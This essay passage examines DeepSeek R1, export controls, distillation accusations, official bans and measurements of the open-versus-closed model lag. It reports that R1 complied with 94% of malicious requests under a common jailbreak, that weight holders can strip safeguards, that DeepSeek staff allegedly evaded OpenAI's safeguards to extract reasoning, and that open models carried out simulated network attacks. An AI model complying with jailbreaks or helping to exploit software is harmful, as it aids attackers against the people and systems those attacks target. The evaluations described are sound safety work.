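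Zhang's argument fits some of DeepSeek's engineering. The H800's slow links gave DeepSeek a strong reason to find ways to keep chips calculating while data moved between them. But the mixture of experts and the compressed memory save money on any chip, so a company free to buy any chip would want them too. And even if scarcity did make Chinese engineers more inventive, they could still have done more with more chips, as Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, argued on a podcast that weekend. Liang Wenfeng had similarly told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the chip embargo, not a lack of money.

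Amodei's argument is weakest where it depends on forecasts, such as his expectation that rising costs would soon put good reasoning models out of most companies' reach. Nearly two years later, Chinese developers are still publishing models that are only months behind the best closed ones. He may have overestimated how much chips matter, or Chinese developers may have found another way to keep up, such as distillation.

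US policy moved towards Amodei's position and then away from it. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence to sell the H20, a chip he had wanted banned, to China. It relented in July. In December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue.

### The distillation dispute

If DeepSeek learned a lot from OpenAI's models, companies with closed models can partly control how far open models lag behind, by blocking suspicious customers or showing less of their models' reasoning. These measures will achieve little if DeepSeek didn't need OpenAI's models.

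OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation, which its terms of use forbid for building competing models. It did not publish the evidence. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence". According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024.

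That observation, if correct, shows that DeepSeek had access to OpenAI's answers, but not what DeepSeek did with them. OpenAI also hid o1's full chain of thought, so ordinary access would not have supplied the kind of reasoning that R1 writes. In April, OpenAI addressed this objection by telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract reasoning.

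DeepSeek replied in detail in September 2025 in its exchanges with the referees of its *Nature* paper. It said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, and that any OpenAI text in the base model's training data had come from ordinary web pages. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported the views of two outside researchers. Huan Sun of Ohio State University found the rebuttal as convincing as one could expect in a publication. Lewis Tunstall, who had refereed the paper, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had not used OpenAI's examples, but said that other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested the method was good enough without them. Those attempts do not show whether DeepSeek used the examples anyway to save time.

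The accusations grew in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both reported large distillation campaigns by Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. In April the White House made similar accusations, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes, and the State Department asked its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments.

The most specific official accusation came in September 2026, in a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies accuse DeepSeek and five other companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They say that DeepSeek used such campaigns to train both V3 and R1, and that it targeted reasoning in particular. This contradicts what DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees.

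A few billion tokens would add very little to the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. But they could easily equal the 800,000 examples it used to fine-tune R1, and a modest amount of good material makes a large difference at that stage. So the charge is plausible in scale, even though the total covers six companies and nearly two years. Such data can't explain R1-Zero's improvement during reinforcement learning, where fixed rules scored the model's own attempts.

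The Chinese embassy in Washington had already called the White House's claims "pure slander" in April, according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. The embassy has also said that China takes protecting intellectual property seriously. The September advisory recommends that American companies take countermeasures but imposes no penalties.

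Some Americans also reject the idea that distillation is theft. In the August 2026 essay, quoted in ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026), Zuckerberg defended the principle "that you can learn from anything you can observe". But Lambert points out that the conditions of Meta's own licence for Muse Spark Open extend to the model's outputs, which leaves it unclear whether other developers may safely train on them.

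### Laws, bans and official plans

On the day of the market fall, Trump called DeepSeek both "a wakeup call for our industries" and a "positive development", according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025). He announced no new rules in response. A week earlier, he had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and had commissioned the NTIA report on open weights. Sacks said DeepSeek's success proved Trump was right to revoke the order.

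Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, made the harshest proposal. On 29 January 2025 he introduced a bill to ban the import of AI technology from China, the export of American AI technology to China, and joint research. The import ban appears to cover downloading R1, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Congress has not passed the bill, which expires in January 2027 with the current Congress. It would be hard to enforce because by September 2025 people had already downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

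The House committee on competition with China published a report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, in April 2025. The committee accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, censoring answers to suit the Communist Party, copying American models and using restricted chips. It wanted tighter export controls and better enforcement. The H20 licence requirement became public the same week, but the government had told Nvidia about it before the report came out. Later decisions on the H20 and H200 went against the committee's advice.

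Governments found it easier to agree on banning DeepSeek from official devices. Taiwan and Australia did so in early February 2025, as did Texas, New York and Virginia, while several South Korean ministries blocked access. Italy's data protection authority went further and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. South Korea's regulator halted new downloads of the app in February and allowed them again in April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy terms. Two members of the US House proposed a ban covering all federal devices. Congress has so far legislated mainly for the military. The defence act that Trump signed in December 2025 orders the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems.

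Most of these bans were a response to the app, which stores users' data on servers in China. People who run the downloaded weights on their own machines send no data to DeepSeek. Microsoft began offering R1 to its cloud customers on 29 January 2025, while it was reportedly still investigating whether DeepSeek had taken OpenAI's data.

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which treats open weights as a strategic asset. The plan warns that open models could become global standards in business and research, and says those models should be American. It recommends giving start-ups and academics better access to computing power and encouraging small businesses to adopt open models. It leaves the decision to publish weights entirely to the developer, and neither requires nor suggests a lag. The plan is not a law, and its practical effects have been modest. In August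 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia together committed $152 million to a non-profit institute in Seattle to build open models for science. A year later Zuckerberg was still asking the government to lower barriers to open models, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

China's government embraced DeepSeek. Liang met Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025, the day R1 came out, and attended a meeting of business leaders with President Xi Jinping in February. When other countries restricted the app, the foreign ministry accused them of politicising trade and denied that China ever requires companies to collect data illegally. In July 2025, three days after the American plan appeared, Li proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation and said China would share its technology with other countries. Chinese companies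 have kept publishing their models' weights. Lambert estimated in October 2026 that, without Muse Spark Open and another American model announced that week, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

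## How far behind open models were, and whether a safe lag survived

When DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, its lag behind OpenAI depended on which OpenAI model one compared it with.

| OpenAI model | Date | R1's lag |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Released 12 September 2024 | 130 days, or 4.3 months |
| o1-1217 | Released 17 December 2024 | 34 days |
| o3 | Announced 20 December 2024, released 16 April 2025 | R1 had not caught up |

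The 34-day gap understates R1's lag, because o1-1217 updated a model that OpenAI had first released on 5 December. For safety purposes, counting from o1-preview is more useful, because that release first let outsiders see what such a model could do and start preparing. R1 was close to the best released models but behind OpenAI's unreleased o3, for which OpenAI had already reported 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with R1's 49.2%.

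V3 was further behind than R1. Amodei judged it close to American models that had been trained 7 to 10 months earlier. By release date, V3 followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet by about six months. He expected R1's near-parity to be brief because the leading companies would soon spend far more on reasoning training.

### What later measurements found

If Amodei was right, the lag should have grown after January 2025. An early check, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025), used WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that models solve by writing code. Neither R1 nor DeepSeek's improved R1 of May 2025 reached o1's level on it, and no other open model had done so eleven months after o1-preview's release.

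A larger analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?* (2026), covers 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones. It divides each benchmark into score levels, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model reaching a level and the first open model doing so. R1 was the first open model to reach several levels that o1-preview had been the first closed model to reach, and each of these counts as a lag of 4.3 months in January 2025. Across about 110 such measurements, the lag was smallest around R1's release and has since grown to 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones.

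The figures cover only gaps that open models have already closed, so they can't show how long today's best closed models will stay ahead.

Epoch AI instead combines many benchmarks into a single index. In October 2025 it estimated that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023 (3.5 in its method note, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3). For January to May 2026, it measured each day's lag by counting back to the last date on which the best closed model was no better than the best open model available that day. The average was four months.

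*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a third method and gets a different history. It compares each open model that set a new open record on the Intelligence Index, a measure from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, with the earliest closed model that scored at least as high. The lag was widest for V3, which matched Claude 3 Opus 9.8 months later. It has since shrunk to between 2 and 3.5 months.

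### Why the measurements disagree

The two methods conflict less than they seem to. Both date a lag by the open model's release, and V3 and R1 came out 25 days apart. A long lag in December is compatible with a short one in January because V3, an ordinary chatbot, closed an old gap, while R1 closed a recent one. But the methods give conflicting results for what happened afterwards.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, shows how much estimates of the lag depend on the method. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested it too.

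| Source | Basis of comparison | V4 Pro's lag |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated attack on a company network | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | Broad set of benchmarks | About 8 months |

The choice of closed model explains some of the spread. The 2.2-month lag starts at the release of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Counting instead from GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025 and scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's index, would double the lag to 4.4 months, even though the two models' scores are well within each other's margin of error.

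Public and private tests differ even more. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On GPQA Diamond, whose science questions are public, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 90.9%. On a private software test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 60.7%. The most likely explanation is that open developers tune their models more heavily to public tests. But private tests also have faults. OpenAI has access to most of the problems in one of them, FrontierMath, and testers often run open models through outside hosts, whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores.

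Epoch's estimate of the lag also depends on how it defines "catching up". It counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of resampled scores. Requiring the open model's score to be strictly higher would raise the estimate from four months to six.

Epoch estimated in November 2024 that open models were about a year behind closed ones, but its later index suggests that the lag R1 supposedly ended was a matter of months. On that index, Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model in the summer of 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

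The private tests are probably the better guide to danger, because people who misuse a model will give it tasks its developer never prepared it for. Their results support Amodei's prediction that near-parity would be brief. But they now show a lag of 8–10 months, about the same as he gave for V3, so open models have only returned to roughly their earlier distance.

### Whether R1 was dangerous enough to test the idea

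A short lag does little harm if the openly released model can't do much damage. In its revised paper on R1, DeepSeek rated the model's safety without external filtering as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and said that adding a filtering system improved it considerably. It conceded that users could trick R1 into giving dangerous answers, that better reasoning would make harmful plans more workable, and that further training could remove the model's protections.

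Amodei was harsher in an interview soon after R1's release with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. Anthropic had tested whether models would produce information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model did worse than basically any other Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". But he did not think the models of the time were "literally dangerous in this way", though they might be later that year or the next. Amodei runs a competitor and gave no figures, but his second remark is more believable because it weakens his own case against DeepSeek.

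The US government published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. When testers used a common jailbreak, the May 2025 version of R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

That difference matters less than it seems to, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. The model's abilities once it no longer refuses matter more. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by an international panel of experts, noted that several companies had added safeguards to new models during 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Most of these were closed models stronger than R1.

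R1 was a poor test of whether society can cope when a dangerous capability spreads. It did show that a capable company could get within a few months of OpenAI and would publish its best model without waiting.

### The open models of 2026

Hacking has since provided a more serious test. AISI gave models 70 short tasks and a simulated attack on a company network, whose 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and got as far into the network as one released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. So the lag in hacking was fairly long in the year of R1 and has since shrunk, while the LessWrong analysis found the reverse for general ability.

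In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and promised the weights within two weeks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, in tests by the evaluator Arena. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was weaker at hacking, reaching step 17 of a network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Those models also gained full control of the target program in about 20 of 41 tests, and Kimi K3 in none. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

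Z.ai followed in August with GLM-5.3. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company kept GLM-5.2's base model and changed only the later training. The new model's score on tests of exploiting software flaws more than doubled, and Z.ai admitted that this ability had grown faster than it expected. A developer can't plan a safe release around an ability it doesn't anticipate, although Z.ai noticed this one before publishing the weights.

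It then held them back for two weeks of safety work, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen that this showed Chinese companies were becoming more sophisticated about the risks of open weights. The delay was very short, but a company outside American control chose to make it.

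Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3 had reached the hacking ability that closed models had 6–7 months earlier. Epoch probably counts closed models with restricted access, because its hacking index already included Mythos Preview in June, and Anthropic had given that model only to selected organisations in April. Including Mythos Preview makes no difference to this figure, because 6–7 months before August is January or February, before the model appeared.

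Restricted models matter more for what comes next. Epoch judged Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. If open models stay 6–7 months behind that trend, they will match Mythos Preview about 13 or 14 months after its release, around the middle of 2027. GLM-5.3's sudden gain is a reason not to rely on that date.

### Three positions on the lag

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, came close to saying that R1 had ended the idea of a safe lag when he complained that Biden, in his order, had held American companies back without asking whether China would do the same. The best argument for this view is that the second assumption behind a safe lag, that every capable open developer trails or can be made to trail, is wrong. Nobody could make DeepSeek wait, and if only American companies held back their weights, the world would build on Chinese ones. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei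 called the argument that China would overtake an America that slowed itself down "absolutely correct".

Still, Sacks's point shows only that the US can't impose a lag on everybody. The accidental lag survived R1, and American restraint has had some effect. By Epoch's measure, no open model had matched Mythos Preview four months after its release, and Anthropic had not published the model's weights. A single company with a frontier model could end the lag at any time by publishing its weights.

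Amodei holds the second position, that a lead is worth having and lengthening. He told ChinaTalk that the US should aim for a two-year lead over China, the longest he considered feasible, and could spend perhaps six months of it making its own models safe. Export controls were his main tool. He was talking about the US lead over China, which differs slightly from the lag between closed and open models, since he would worry about a powerful Chinese model whether or not its weights were public. But if open models lag by four to ten months, a six-month pause for safety work would use up most or all of that time.

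AISI instead wants defenders to spend the months using the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before anyone can use open models to exploit them. This needs no pause, so even a short lag helps. It does depend on the third assumption, that somebody uses the time, and the record on that is mixed. Security officials from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June 2026 that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington was slowing the preparations. The White House has since set up a voluntary review of frontier models for hacking risks, but according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026), the review leaves out open models.

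Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, takes the third position in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She thinks it is unrealistic to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands for good, and fears that trying would require authoritarian controls. She would rather make the most of what she calls adaptation buffers, the time between when somebody first demonstrates a capability, usually at great expense, and when it is cheap enough to be widely available. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling the spread of capabilities gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that society should also work to reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread.

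An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University compares AI with nuclear weapons. Controlling nuclear weapons has been enormously costly, and was feasible only because they need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Chips are a similar bottleneck for training frontier models, but nothing comparable limits the copying of published weights.

Even after an open model catches up with closed ones, it may at first be too large or expensive for most people to run, so some buffer can remain. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with frontier models within a year. Renting a large model can be cheap much sooner. In AISI's network test, a full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' own prices, though V4 Pro did not get as far.

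Toner's position therefore also depends on a delay. The main difference from AISI's is that Toner has given up on prolonging it. The hard question for both is whether defenders can act within a year. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, is optimistic, and told The Next Web that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and couldn't have done so if the lag had been longer. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI answered that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang does.

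A finding from October 2026 supports Papadatos. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code of its security fixes before users receive the update, leaving them exposed in the meantime to flaws it has already repaired. Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each.
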